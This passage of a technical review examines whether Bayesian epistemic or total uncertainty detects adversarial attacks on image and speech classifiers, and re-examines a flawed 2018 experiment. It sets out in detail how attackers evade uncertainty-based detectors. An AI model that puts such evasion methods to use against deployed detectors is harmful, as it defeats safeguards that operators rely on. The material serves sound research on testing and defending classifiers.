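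The theorem gives no reason to prefer epistemic uncertainty to total uncertainty. Its last step uses entropy, so rejecting every input whose total uncertainty exceeds 0.47 bits would reject every input outside the regions. Epistemic uncertainty becomes useful only if the data include ambiguous images, which the theorem excludes. Gal and Smith suggest adapting the proof to such data by replacing entropy with mutual information.

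The invariance condition is there to preserve coverage. Gal and Smith illustrate it with a problem from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in which the two classes are concentric high-dimensional spheres. A Bayesian neural network without built-in invariance would be uncertain about every point far from its training points. It would have no adversarial inputs but would also reject most ordinary ones. If rotating an input cannot change the network's output, one training point on each sphere determines the label of every other point on that sphere. For photographs, however, nobody can list all the changes that preserve the label.

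Gal and Smith acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove such a classifier exists. The second condition also assumes most of what a detector needs, since the hard part in practice is getting uncertainty to rise quickly enough between an image and its altered copy.

In one experiment, an autoencoder generated 5,000 training images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a known distribution, which made it possible to calculate how probable any image was. Attacks on an ordinary network made the images less probable, as the off-manifold argument predicts. For a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), mutual information was high for improbable images.

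They then attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, a variant of BIM that carries part of each step into the next. With changes limited to 0.2 per pixel, the attack changed the ordinary network's label for 97% of images, while random noise of the same size changed 3%. The attack changed the HMC network's label for 32% of images and noise changed 23%, so the attack did little better than noise. Average predictive entropy under attack was 0.59 for the HMC network and 0.03 for the ordinary one, so a total uncertainty score would also have revealed the attack.

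The attack was weaker than the strongest available because it used a fresh posterior sample for each gradient, which approximates averaging the samples' separate gradients. The task was also easy, with three classes and images that vary in only two dimensions.

### Where dropout is confident about nonsense

Dropout falls well short of the second condition. When Smith and Gal mapped dropout's mutual information across the autoencoder's codes, they found "holes", regions far from the training data where the network was confident. One image from a hole was a meaningless shape that the network confidently labelled a 2. Gal and Smith found that dropout's mutual information was zero at some points where HMC's was not. They attribute the holes to dropout's samples staying near one solution.

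An attacker can look for holes without using gradients. Gal and Smith laid a grid over the codes, measured the network's uncertainty about each decoded image, and kept the confident ones that were farthest from the training data. The network assigned a probability above 0.9 to 76% of these images, compared with 60% for a fast gradient attack. The holes are evidently not hard to find, though the difference between the two attacks could easily be chance, because Gal and Smith made only about 15 images with the grid.

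Smith and Gal proposed an ensemble of dropout networks trained from different random starting points, treating all their predictions as posterior samples. If the networks reach different solutions, one may be uncertain or disagree where another has a hole. The ensemble's uncertainty map had fewer holes. On MNIST, an ensemble of four reduced the success rate of the momentum attack from 37% to 26% with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, and from 91% to 79% with a limit of 0.175. On attacked photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five raised the AUROC of mutual information from 0.63 to 0.77. Most of the problem remains, since the attack still succeeds on 79% of MNIST images at the larger limit. Smith and Gal also caution that an ensemble matches the true posterior only if the posterior consists of many separate peaks of similar weight and training reaches each about equally often.

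### Distance from the data or closeness to a boundary

If uncertainty measures distance from the manifold, moving an image farther from it should make the classifier less certain. The two versions of BIM in Feinman and colleagues' experiments provide a test. One stops as soon as the predicted label changes, and the other continues for a fixed number of steps well beyond that point. The table gives the average Euclidean distance each version moved the images.

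| Images | Version of BIM | Distance moved | Share more uncertain than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Stops at the label change | 2.62 | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Continues | 5.37 | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stops at the label change | 0.48 | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Continues | 2.14 | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the longer BIM attack moved the images more than four times as far, yet it left 96% of them no more uncertain than before. Distance alone also doesn't easily explain the comparison with random noise. Under the other attacks, between 68% and 99.5% of attacked images were more uncertain than copies with a comparable amount of random noise. Noise should also move images off the manifold, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size.

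Closeness to a class boundary explains both results. Each posterior sample places the boundary in a slightly different position, so the samples classify an image near it differently. An attack moves an image toward the boundary, while random noise mostly does not. Once the attack has moved the image past every sample's boundary, the samples all predict the same wrong class.

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) observed this pattern in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*. As they raised the limit on a BIM attack against one image, epistemic uncertainty peaked roughly where the predicted label changed and then fell. Across the MNIST test set, the AUROC of the epistemic score dropped from 0.93 at a limit of 0.12 to 0.60 at 0.30. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.89 when they doubled the limit from 0.02 to 0.04, so stronger attacks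 do not always lower the AUROC over the ranges they tested.

Smith and Gal recognised part of this problem. Attacks raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, which tends to make the prediction confident and so reduce its entropy. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so it must also fall if the attack goes far enough.

Stutz and colleagues found that their attacked images left the manifold, but only by about the size of the change itself, which an attacker keeps small. Li and Gal also acknowledged that attacks which minimise the change can stay near the manifold. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore reveal such attacks only if the sampled models start to disagree within that short distance.

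### Attacks that never leave the manifold

An attacker can also search among natural-looking images. Stutz and colleagues did this by changing an image's code in an autoencoder-like network instead of its pixels. The resulting errors came from meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial inputs, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors that a search uncovers. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that its approximate on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. The off-manifold argument gives no reason to expect high uncertainty on such images.

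Epistemic uncertainty might still detect them if they lie in gaps between the training points. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) tested this on the concentric spheres, using 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points. The model could represent the true boundary, and the labels had no noise, so all the uncertainty was epistemic. The attack searched the spheres for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class. In the table, "Markov chain Monte Carlo" (MCMC) is the family of sampling methods that includes HMC.

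| Method | Average probability of the right class on ordinary points | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same attack, new set of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with a better prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The single model made fewer than one error in 100,000 ordinary points, yet the search found points that it was nearly certain about but got wrong. With MCMC, the classifier gave the two classes close to even odds at the worst point, so a rejection rule would reject it. With the better prior, which favoured similar weights for all 500 dimensions, as the symmetry of a sphere suggests, the classifier labelled even the worst point correctly. An ensemble of 1,000 models helped very little because its members made the same errors.

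The last column separates two causes of failure. When Bekasov and Murray drew new MCMC samples, the wrong-class probability on the points they had already found fell from 0.558 to 0.205. Much of the attack's success had therefore come from chance features of one set of samples. The ensemble's errors stayed almost the same, so they came from the training method. The better prior's success is harder to reproduce elsewhere because the researchers chose it knowing the shape of the answer.

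### What exact Bayesian inference would guarantee

These results fit a more general argument, which follows from the rules of probability and not from experiments. If the model, its prior and the inference are all correct, the classifier's probabilities are right on average at any input that someone chooses using only the training data. This holds even after a long search for a bad input, because the search uses only information that the posterior already includes. If such a classifier is 99% confident on the inputs that the search selects, it will be wrong on about 1% of them.

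If a Bayesian classifier is systematically overconfident under attack, therefore, its model or prior is wrong, its inference is inexact, or the attacker has extra information. Attackers usually have extra information because they know the true label.

The right prior would restrict even these attackers. People see the same digit after a tiny change, so a suitable prior might make the classifier assign 99% probability to an image and its altered copy sharing a label. The classifier could not then assign 99% to "7" for the original and 99% to "3" for the copy, because those predictions together imply at least a 98% probability that the labels differ. A network that makes both predictions has either a prior that does not reflect how people see small changes or a poor approximation to the posterior.

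## Did epistemic uncertainty detect attacks that total uncertainty missed?

Epistemic uncertainty probably did not detect attacks that total uncertainty missed. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, could detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs, while predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, did worse than chance. Feng and colleagues later found faults in the code, one of which directly inflated the result for mutual information. After they corrected the faults, neither score detected the attacks. Experiments on other data have given mixed results about which score is better, and none of them repeats the original test.

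### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Many defences that work on MNIST fail on harder images, so Smith and Gal also tested their detector on photographs of cats and dogs from ASIRRA, a captcha. They took a ResNet (a common type of deep image network) trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer for the two classes. The posterior samples therefore differed only at the end of the network. They ran each image through the network 20 times and computed both uncertainty scores from the 20 predictions.

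The detector had to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. The ordinary images were test photographs and copies of them with random noise added, so a detector that reacted to any disturbance would raise false alarms. The attacks were BIM, the momentum method and FGSM, and each could change a pixel by at most 5 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The table gives the AUROCs for the dropout network. The columns marked "successful" leave out attacks that did not change the predicted label.

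| Attack | Limit | Entropy | Mutual information | Entropy, successful | Mutual information, successful | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.062 | 0.733 | 90% |
| Momentum | 5 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.041 | 0.669 | 92% |
| FGSM | 5 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.465 | 0.497 | 56% |
| BIM | 10 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 0.072 | 0.723 | 92% |
| Momentum | 10 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 0.044 | 0.665 | 91% |
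| FGSM | 10 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.514 | 0.491 | 55% |

Only mutual information detected attacks clearly better than chance. In the published version of the paper, Smith and Gal conclude that it is "the most appropriate and effective" measure for this task, though they add that dropout is not a very convincing defence.

The best AUROC, 0.73, is modest even at face value. If the scores for clean and attacked inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 22% of attacks. Against FGSM, mutual information did no better than chance once failed attacks were excluded, so its small advantage there came from images whose labels the attack had not changed. Those images may have ended up close to the class boundary, where posterior samples disagree.

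In Smith and Gal's tests on these photographs, BIM at a limit of 5 changed the same network's label for 90% of images with dropout on and 76% with dropout off. These figures are evidence against their claim that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones.

### What an AUROC of 0.07 means

An AUROC of 0.07 means that a random attacked image had lower entropy than a random ordinary one 93% of the time, so the classifier was usually more certain about the attacked image.

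Total uncertainty was lower on attacked images even though epistemic uncertainty, which is part of it, was higher. An example with two posterior samples and uncertainties measured in bits shows how this can happen.

| Image | Probability of the predicted class from each sample | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 and 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |
| Attacked | 0.99 and 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.019 |

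Both samples give nearly the same uncertain prediction for the ordinary image, so nearly all its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Both give confident predictions for the attacked image, but their degrees of confidence differ. Its epistemic uncertainty is therefore tiny, but far higher than the ordinary image's. Such cases must have been common in the experiment, because mutual information can't exceed entropy and the entropy of attacked images was low. The detector therefore relied on small differences between small numbers, which 20 samples estimate poorly.

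Smith and Gal suggest that entropy had a high rate of false alarms because many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. This fits their general argument for leaving out aleatoric uncertainty, but it can't be the whole explanation unless nearly all the photographs were ambiguous to the network. If every ambiguous photograph had higher entropy than every attacked one, and entropy could not distinguish the remaining photographs from attacked ones, an AUROC of 0.071 would require 86% of the ordinary photographs to be ambiguous. The captcha relied on people finding these photographs easy, so ambiguity on that scale would be a flaw in the network's estimates, not a property of the images.

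A simpler explanation is that iterative attacks push the image well past the class boundary, where the classifier is confident in the wrong class. FGSM, which takes only one step, changed little more than half of the labels, and its entropy AUROCs were close to 0.5.

### Flagging images for being too certain

A detector can also treat low entropy as suspicious. Reversing the score in this way turns an AUROC of 0.071 into 0.929, so the reversed test would have separated BIM attacks from ordinary images much better than mutual information did. Against the momentum attack, its AUROC would have been 0.952. On the published figures, total uncertainty therefore distinguished the iterative attacks better than epistemic uncertainty did, but the attacked images tended to have lower total uncertainty than ordinary ones, contrary to expectation.

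Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of test on other image sets in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They attacked one network with PGD and found that the entropy of its predictions fell. When they treated low uncertainty as a sign of attack, this entropy detected attacks better than any of their other scores. They explain that this is no defence because an attacker could add a constraint that keeps the entropy close to that of the original image.

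With two classes, the attacker may not need a constraint. As an attack raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.5 to 0.99, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits and passes through every value in between. An attacker who knows the typical entropy of ordinary photographs can stop at that value. If it is 0.7 bits, the attacker stops when the wrong class has a probability of about 0.81, and the classifier gives the wrong answer with normal entropy.

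Even without such an attacker, the reversed test would reject the answers that the classifier is most confident about, which on ordinary images are the most likely to be right. The designer would also have to know in advance whether an attack would raise or lower the score. In the 2017 experiments on MNIST, most attacks raised uncertainty, so a detector built to flag low values would have missed them.

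### Three faults in the code

Smith and Gal published their code, which allowed Feng and colleagues to check it. They found three faults.

The code put the whole network in training mode. This keeps dropout on, as Monte Carlo dropout requires, but it also makes batch normalisation rescale the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. At test time, batch normalisation should use fixed values saved from training, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others.

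The code also processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so a batch's mean and variance could indicate which kind it contained. A real classifier would not receive its inputs sorted this way. This sorting could help a detector, but its effect on each score is hard to predict.

After adding noise, the code clipped every pixel to the wrong range, between 0 and 1. The images were on a scale of 0 to 255, centred by subtracting an average, so nearly every pixel became 0 or 1. The difference between those values is negligible on that scale, so the noisy photographs became almost identical blanks. The posterior samples hardly disagreed about these images, which gave them very low epistemic uncertainty.

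This fault favours mutual information because the noisy images counted as ordinary, and their low scores made the attacked images' scores look high by comparison. An AUROC against a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. Suppose half of the ordinary images were noisy copies, all with lower mutual information than any attacked image, and the score did no better than chance against the other half. The AUROC would be (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, slightly above the best figure that Smith and Gal reported. The noisy copies alone could therefore account for the whole result, although the true proportions may have been different.

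The same calculation suggests that the blanks were not the only cause of entropy's very low AUROC. If half the ordinary images were clean and the combined AUROC was 0.071, the AUROC against clean images alone could be at most 0.142.

Feng and colleagues report that correcting batch normalisation made the problem with the noisy images worse. This is probably because batch normalisation in training mode had stretched the tiny differences between the blank images back to a normal range, which partly hid the clipping error. Correcting batch normalisation but not the clipping would therefore have made mutual information look even better.

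**The attack applied softmax twice.** The network's last step is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The attack software was designed for raw scores, so it applied softmax again. For two classes, a second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27, and no prediction can be more extreme than that. The attack therefore used a flattened version of the loss. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in the code of every study they re-examined, and say that it weakens attacks.

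A weak attack can make a detector look better than it is, because posterior samples still disagree on an image that has barely crossed the boundary. But the effect may have been small here. With two classes, the flattened loss still rises whenever the probability of the true class falls, so its gradient points in the same direction as the correct one. FGSM and BIM use only the sign of the gradient, so a smaller gradient doesn't change the attack unless it becomes too small for the computer to represent. BIM also changed at least 90% of the labels despite the fault. With more than two classes, the second softmax can change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

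### After the correction, neither score works

Feng and colleagues corrected the faults and measured selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the inputs that the classifier doesn't reject. The way selective accuracy changes as the rejection rate rises shows whether a score picks out attacked images. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, 50 are clean and classified correctly, and 50 are attacked and misclassified. Without rejection, accuracy is 50%. The table shows the accuracy after 20 inputs are rejected.

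| Which inputs the score rejects | Correct answers left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attacked | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| 10 attacked, 10 clean | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| 20 clean | 30 of 80 | 37.5% |

A working detector should therefore give a rising curve. A flat curve means the score does no better than rejecting at random, and a falling curve means it rejects clean images before attacked ones.

They repeated the original ten-step attack at a limit of 10 and added two stronger ones. The first was a 40-step PGD attack on the averaged prediction, which drew 10 posterior samples at each step. Its gradients became small in places, so they designed a second attack that started with dropout off, then took another 40 steps targeting the dropout network's uncertainty. This attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%.

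The curves for both scores were flat or falling. Detection was no better than chance even under the ten-step attack, which is designed only to reduce accuracy, and the decline was clearer under the 40-step attack. Feng and colleagues conclude that using epistemic uncertainty instead of total uncertainty has no advantage.

The re-evaluation agrees with the original paper about total uncertainty. An entropy AUROC of 0.07 already meant that a threshold would reject ordinary images first, and such a score should give a falling curve. The re-evaluation differs on epistemic uncertainty, which no longer appeared to detect the attacks. The two scores came out equal because both failed, so the re-evaluation gives no reason to think that total uncertainty is a good detector.

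### How much the re-evaluation settles

The criticism of the 2018 result is convincing. The clipping error is visible in the published code, and its effect on mutual information is easy to explain and large enough to matter. Smith and Gal do not appear to have published a reply. Their follow-up, which used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, came out in June 2018, six years before the criticism.

There is no corrected figure to replace 0.73, because Feng and colleagues did not publish AUROCs for the corrected experiment. They argue that AUROC can't be compared with their own summary of selective accuracy. The curves still allow a rough inference about AUROC. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, a flat curve means that each threshold rejects the same share of both groups, which is an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A falling curve means an AUROC below 0.5. Real classifiers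 get some clean images wrong and some attacked images right, so the match is only approximate, but a corrected AUROC well above 0.5 would be hard to reconcile with these curves.

The re-evaluation also covers only one dataset and one very crude posterior. Only the last layer varies between posterior samples, so an attack that corrupts the features they share causes errors in all of them at once. Smith and Gal attributed dropout's vulnerability to attack at least partly to its poor approximation of the posterior. A failure with this posterior does not show that epistemic uncertainty would fail with a better one.

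Feng and colleagues then tested several other Bayesian methods, but used only total uncertainty because they had seen no advantage in epistemic uncertainty. Their direct evidence that the two scores perform equally under attack therefore comes only from the cats-and-dogs network.

Their criticism also does not apply to the 2018 paper's experiments with blended digits, which used neither the noisy photographs nor the attack code. Those experiments still suggest that mutual information raises fewer false alarms on ambiguous images. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine the follow-up's result on cats and dogs, where an ensemble improved detection by mutual information, so it is unclear whether the same faults affected it.

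In the meantime, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (2022) had based its choice of score on the original finding, citing it as a clear demonstration that epistemic uncertainty "vastly outperformed" total uncertainty at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This claim goes further than even the uncorrected result, because the experiment tested detection of attacked photographs of cats and dogs, not images from a different source.

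### Other tests of both scores

Two studies from 2020 compared total and epistemic scores under PGD, before anyone had found the faults. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, attacked a system that transcribes spoken digits. *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification* attacked classifiers for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It compared standard variational inference with a method that fits a distribution over networks by maximum likelihood, which rewards the distribution only for how well its averaged predictions fit the data.

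The table gives the AUROCs. The epistemic score is mutual information for speech and the variance of the predictions for images.

| Data | Classifier | Total (entropy) | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Deep ensemble | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Speech | Dropout | 0.978 | 0.498 |
| Speech | Variational inference | 0.988 | 0.794 |
| MNIST | Maximum likelihood | 0.742 | 0.734 |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 0.697 | 0.624 |
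| FashionMNIST | Maximum likelihood | 0.537 | 0.509 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational inference | 0.348 | 0.344 |

Entropy detected attacks better than mutual information in six of the seven rows. For speech with dropout, entropy detected almost every attack and mutual information performed at chance, the reverse of the result for cats and dogs. Most of the differences in the image rows are within the variation between the ten trials, and only the gap for variational inference on MNIST is clearly larger. On FashionMNIST with variational inference, both measures scored well below 0.5, so attacked images generally looked more certain than ordinary ones by either measure.

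The speech results are less general than they look. Däubener and colleagues used the highest entropy at any moment in a recording, so a single high value was enough to reveal an attack. Their attacker had to make the system produce a chosen sequence of digits, which is harder than causing any single error. Against the three uncertainty-aware systems, only 40% to 70% of the words matched the attacker's target. The attacker also didn't try to avoid the detector.

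Their detector also differed in that it learned the normal range of a score from 1,000 untampered recordings and flagged unusually high or low values. An AUROC of 0.498 therefore means that mutual information was neither unusually high nor unusually low under attack. An ordinary network with no posterior samples reached an AUROC of 0.989 with entropy, so the Bayesian methods added almost nothing to detection.

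Detection with epistemic uncertainty did not improve against smaller attacks. When Däubener and colleagues reduced the limit on attack size from 0.05 to 0.02, the AUROC of mutual information fell from 0.794 to 0.462 for variational inference and from 0.993 to 0.964 for the ensemble. The AUROC of entropy rose above 0.99 for every system.

Epistemic uncertainty had its best result in experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues, but only against one kind of attack. They trained ensembles of ten networks on four image sets and attacked a single network, with perturbations limited to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They kept only the images that this network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. Epistemic scores were best at detecting PGD attacks, but total and aleatoric scores detected FGSM attacks better.

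The PGD result is probably due in large part to the attack targeting only one of the ten networks. PGD made that network very confident in a wrong class, while the other nine may have kept some probability on the right one. Mutual information measures this kind of disagreement. An attacker who wants to fool the ensemble would target its averaged prediction and push all ten networks towards the same wrong class. Schweighofer and colleagues did not run such an attack, but they expect it to give similar results because adversarial images often fool other networks of the same type.

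## Can an attacker make both uncertainties low at once?

An attacker can make both uncertainties low at once. Epistemic uncertainty can't exceed total uncertainty, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough in a wrong class gets past a test on either one. Ordinary attacks often do this without taking uncertainty into account. The two tests differ only on attacks that don't make the prediction that confident. An attacker can also raise uncertainty so that the classifier rejects good inputs, and total uncertainty is probably easier to raise than epistemic uncertainty.

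### Why low total uncertainty is enough

Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the samples' expected entropy, which is never negative, so

I(y; θ | x, D) ≤ H( p(y | x, D) )

Suppose one two-class classifier rejects inputs with total uncertainty above 0.5 bits, and another rejects inputs with epistemic uncertainty above 0.1 bits. Any input with total uncertainty below 0.1 bits passes both tests, which happens once the averaged probability of one class exceeds 0.987. An attacker who pushes the wrong class's probability above that level doesn't need to know which score the classifier uses.

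When the averaged prediction is very confident, few samples can disagree with it. If the averaged probability of the wrong class is 0.987, the samples put that class's probability 0.013 below 1 on average. A sample that favours the right class must put it below 0.5, which is more than 0.5 below 1, so fewer than 2.6% of the samples can favour the right class.

The attacker rarely needs confidence as high as 0.987, because that figure covers the worst case, in which every sample is certain and a few disagree with the rest. If the samples nearly agree, epistemic uncertainty is close to zero at much lower confidence. But engineers may set a much lower epistemic threshold, since ordinary inputs often have very little epistemic uncertainty. At a threshold of 0.01 bits, confidence must exceed 0.9991 for the inequality to guarantee that the input passes.

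### Why ordinary attacks lower both

An ordinary attack that pushes an input well past the class boundary makes the classifier confident in the wrong class, so both total and epistemic uncertainty are low. With two classes, this happens whenever the attack can change the input enough, because any probability the true class loses goes to the wrong class.

With more classes, the same is true of a targeted attack, which raises the probability of one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack only tends to have the side effect that Smith and Gal noted. With ten classes, it could reduce the true class's probability to zero and spread the probability evenly over the other nine, which would leave 3.17 bits of entropy.

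On the way, the attack passes through the region of high uncertainty near the boundary. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues also observed this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). An attacker with a tight limit may therefore get stuck where uncertainty is high.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar side effect in Dirichlet-based models. These use a single network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities, so they need no posterior samples. The main uncertainty score was differential entropy, which measures how spread out that distribution is. Larger changes to the input should have been easier to detect, but PGD reduced the accuracy of all four models without a matching rise in detection. In one example, the models were at least as certain about an attacked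 image of a frog, which they classified as a "deer" or a "bird", as they were about the original. Two of the models detected FGSM, the weaker attack, better than PGD.

### Where the two tests disagree

The table shows the two thresholds applied to four attacked images. The first column gives the probability that each posterior sample assigns to the wrong class. Uncertainties are in bits.

| Posterior samples | Total | Epistemic | Total test (0.5) | Epistemic test (0.1) |
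|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% say 1, 8% say 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Accepts | Rejects |
| All say 0.7 | 0.88 | 0 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Half say 1, half say 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Rejects | Rejects |
| All say 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 | Accepts | Accepts |

In the first row, the averaged probability is 0.92, which has an entropy of 0.40 bits. Each sample gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the expected entropy is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic. An attack produces this pattern if it fools most of the samples but not all of them. For example, the attacker may have used substitute networks, or only a few of the possible dropout patterns, so the attack fails on some of the networks the classifier actually runs.

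When every sample is certain, only the epistemic test rejects an input if between 1.3% and 11% of the samples predict a different class from the rest. One network out of ten falls in that range and gives an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. One out of five gives 0.72 bits, so both tests reject. With five confident networks, the number that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended, the epistemic test therefore rejects no inputs that the total test accepts.

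The second row describes an attack that moves all the samples across the boundary together and then stops. This is more likely when the samples are nearly identical, as when dropout affects only the last layer. It can also happen if the attacker minimises disagreement and ignores confidence. If the samples agree exactly, only the total-uncertainty test rejects inputs with a wrong-class probability between 0.5 and 0.89.

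A classifier that rejects inputs failing either test would catch both kinds of attack. It would still accept an input in the last row, which an attack reaches if it continues.

### Defeating a variance detector

In their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked an epistemic score, the dropout variance that Feinman and colleagues had proposed. They added up the variances of the class probabilities over 30 dropout samples and rejected an image if the sum exceeded 0.02. On MNIST, this test caught 96% of simple attacks with fewer than 1% false alarms.

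A similar inequality holds for the variance score as for mutual information. If p̄ is the averaged probability of a class, the variance summed over classes is at most 1 − Σ p̄². An averaged probability of 0.99 for any one class therefore keeps the score below 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which is just under the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner first used their standard attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. This attack did not account for the detector, which caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then added the variance to the attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60%. The search performed poorly because no single weight could balance the variance against the rest of the objective. The variance depends on probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, while the rest of the objective used the network's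 raw scores.

Their successful attack did not include the variance in its objective. It sampled several networks with different dropout patterns and searched for one change to the input that would make all of them predict the chosen wrong class. If enough networks agree, a new dropout pattern will probably give the same answer, and the variance will be low. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

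The attack needed larger changes to the image than an attack on an undefended network. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.68, and the changes were almost visible. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose about fivefold to 1.1, but people still could not see the difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.1 means each colour value typically changed by 0.02.

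The attack also worked against networks the attacker had not seen. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different parts of the data, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% when they allowed an average distance of 4.23. Of the ten defences they tested, they still considered dropout the only one they had not completely broken, because it made attacking a known network nearly as hard as attacking an unknown one.

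They measured only variance, so their result doesn't show that an entropy test would also have failed. Their objective required each network to prefer the wrong class by a margin the attacker chooses. With a small margin, the networks could agree on the wrong class without being confident, as in the second row of the table, and entropy would stay high.

### Asking for high confidence and low uncertainty

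Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, put both requirements into the attack. They looked for the smallest change that met two conditions:

- The classifier gives the wrong class a confidence above 0.95.
- Its uncertainty is no higher than it was for the original input.

With two classes, the first condition limits predictive entropy to 0.29 bits. The second applies to a separate uncertainty score.

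The attack targeted a Gaussian process classifier because the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for an easy search. A Gaussian process classifier is a Bayesian model with a probability distribution over smooth functions instead of network weights. The tasks were spam filtering and telling apart the two classes in each of four pairs, two of MNIST digits and two of clothing items. The attack succeeded on every example, although the confidence was often about 0.948, just short of the goal.

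The second condition required almost no extra change. On one pair of digits, the average size of the change was 0.053 with or without it. On the other, it rose from 0.029 to 0.030, and on spam from 0.006 to 0.008. Carlini and Wagner found large increases, but their baseline was an attack on an undefended network that only had to change the label. Grosse and colleagues started from an attack that already reached high confidence. Together, the results suggest that the attacker needs most of the change to reach confidence that holds across the posterior, and that low epistemic uncertainty then requires little more.

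Grosse and colleagues then gave the attacked inputs to a Bayesian neural network that was not used in the attack. It was often wrong with high confidence and low variance, and it had low confidence on some inputs it classified correctly. They also transferred inputs made with Carlini and Wagner's standard attack on an ordinary network. On these, the Bayesian network was still more uncertain when it was wrong. An attack from a non-Bayesian substitute may therefore affect both scores in ways that an attack from a Bayesian substitute does not. The evidence comes from histograms, so it doesn't give a detection rate. It is also limited to small two-class tasks, and the Gaussian process learned from only 750 examples.

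### Targeting disagreement or confidence

Ledda and colleagues compared two attacks, neither of which tried to change the label. One targeted epistemic uncertainty directly by minimising the variance of predictions across posterior samples. The other targeted confidence by raising the samples' average probability for the class the classifier already favoured. Both used 150 steps of PGD with 30 posterior samples per step, and could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 255.

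In both dropout networks and an ensemble of five, the confidence attack lowered the variance and the entropy of the averaged prediction more than the variance attack did. At the largest limit, the ensemble's variance fell to around 0.000001 and the dropout networks' variance to around 0.0001.

The gradient of the variance probably explains part of the difference. For one class, it is

∇ variance = 2 × average of [ (p − p̄) ∇p ]

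where p is a sample's probability for the class and p̄ the average over the samples. As the samples come to agree, p − p̄ shrinks and the gradient fades. Ledda and colleagues minimised the logarithm of the variance instead, which worked better and partly offsets this. The variance attack also has no reason to prefer agreement at 0.99 over agreement at 0.7. The confidence attack pushes every sample towards certainty, where they must agree.

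These attacks could also hide unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 photographs with 900 from CIFAR-100 and attacked only the CIFAR-100 photographs. The classifiers had learned only the CIFAR-10 classes, so they should have rejected the CIFAR-100 photographs first. As the limit increased, the uncertainty scores became less useful, and eventually the classifiers began to reject CIFAR-10 photographs first.

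### Reversing the order without changing a label

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that leaves every predicted label unchanged. The attack moves each pixel by a fixed amount, in the direction that lowers confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If this would alter the label, the attack halves the change and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone will not reveal the attack.

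They tested dropout versions of two ImageNet classifiers with two scores, predictive entropy (total) and variance (epistemic). For each score, they compared targeting the score itself with targeting the highest softmax probability of the network with dropout switched off. The table gives the percentage error rate on answered images, averaged over all coverage levels, with ten dropout samples. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

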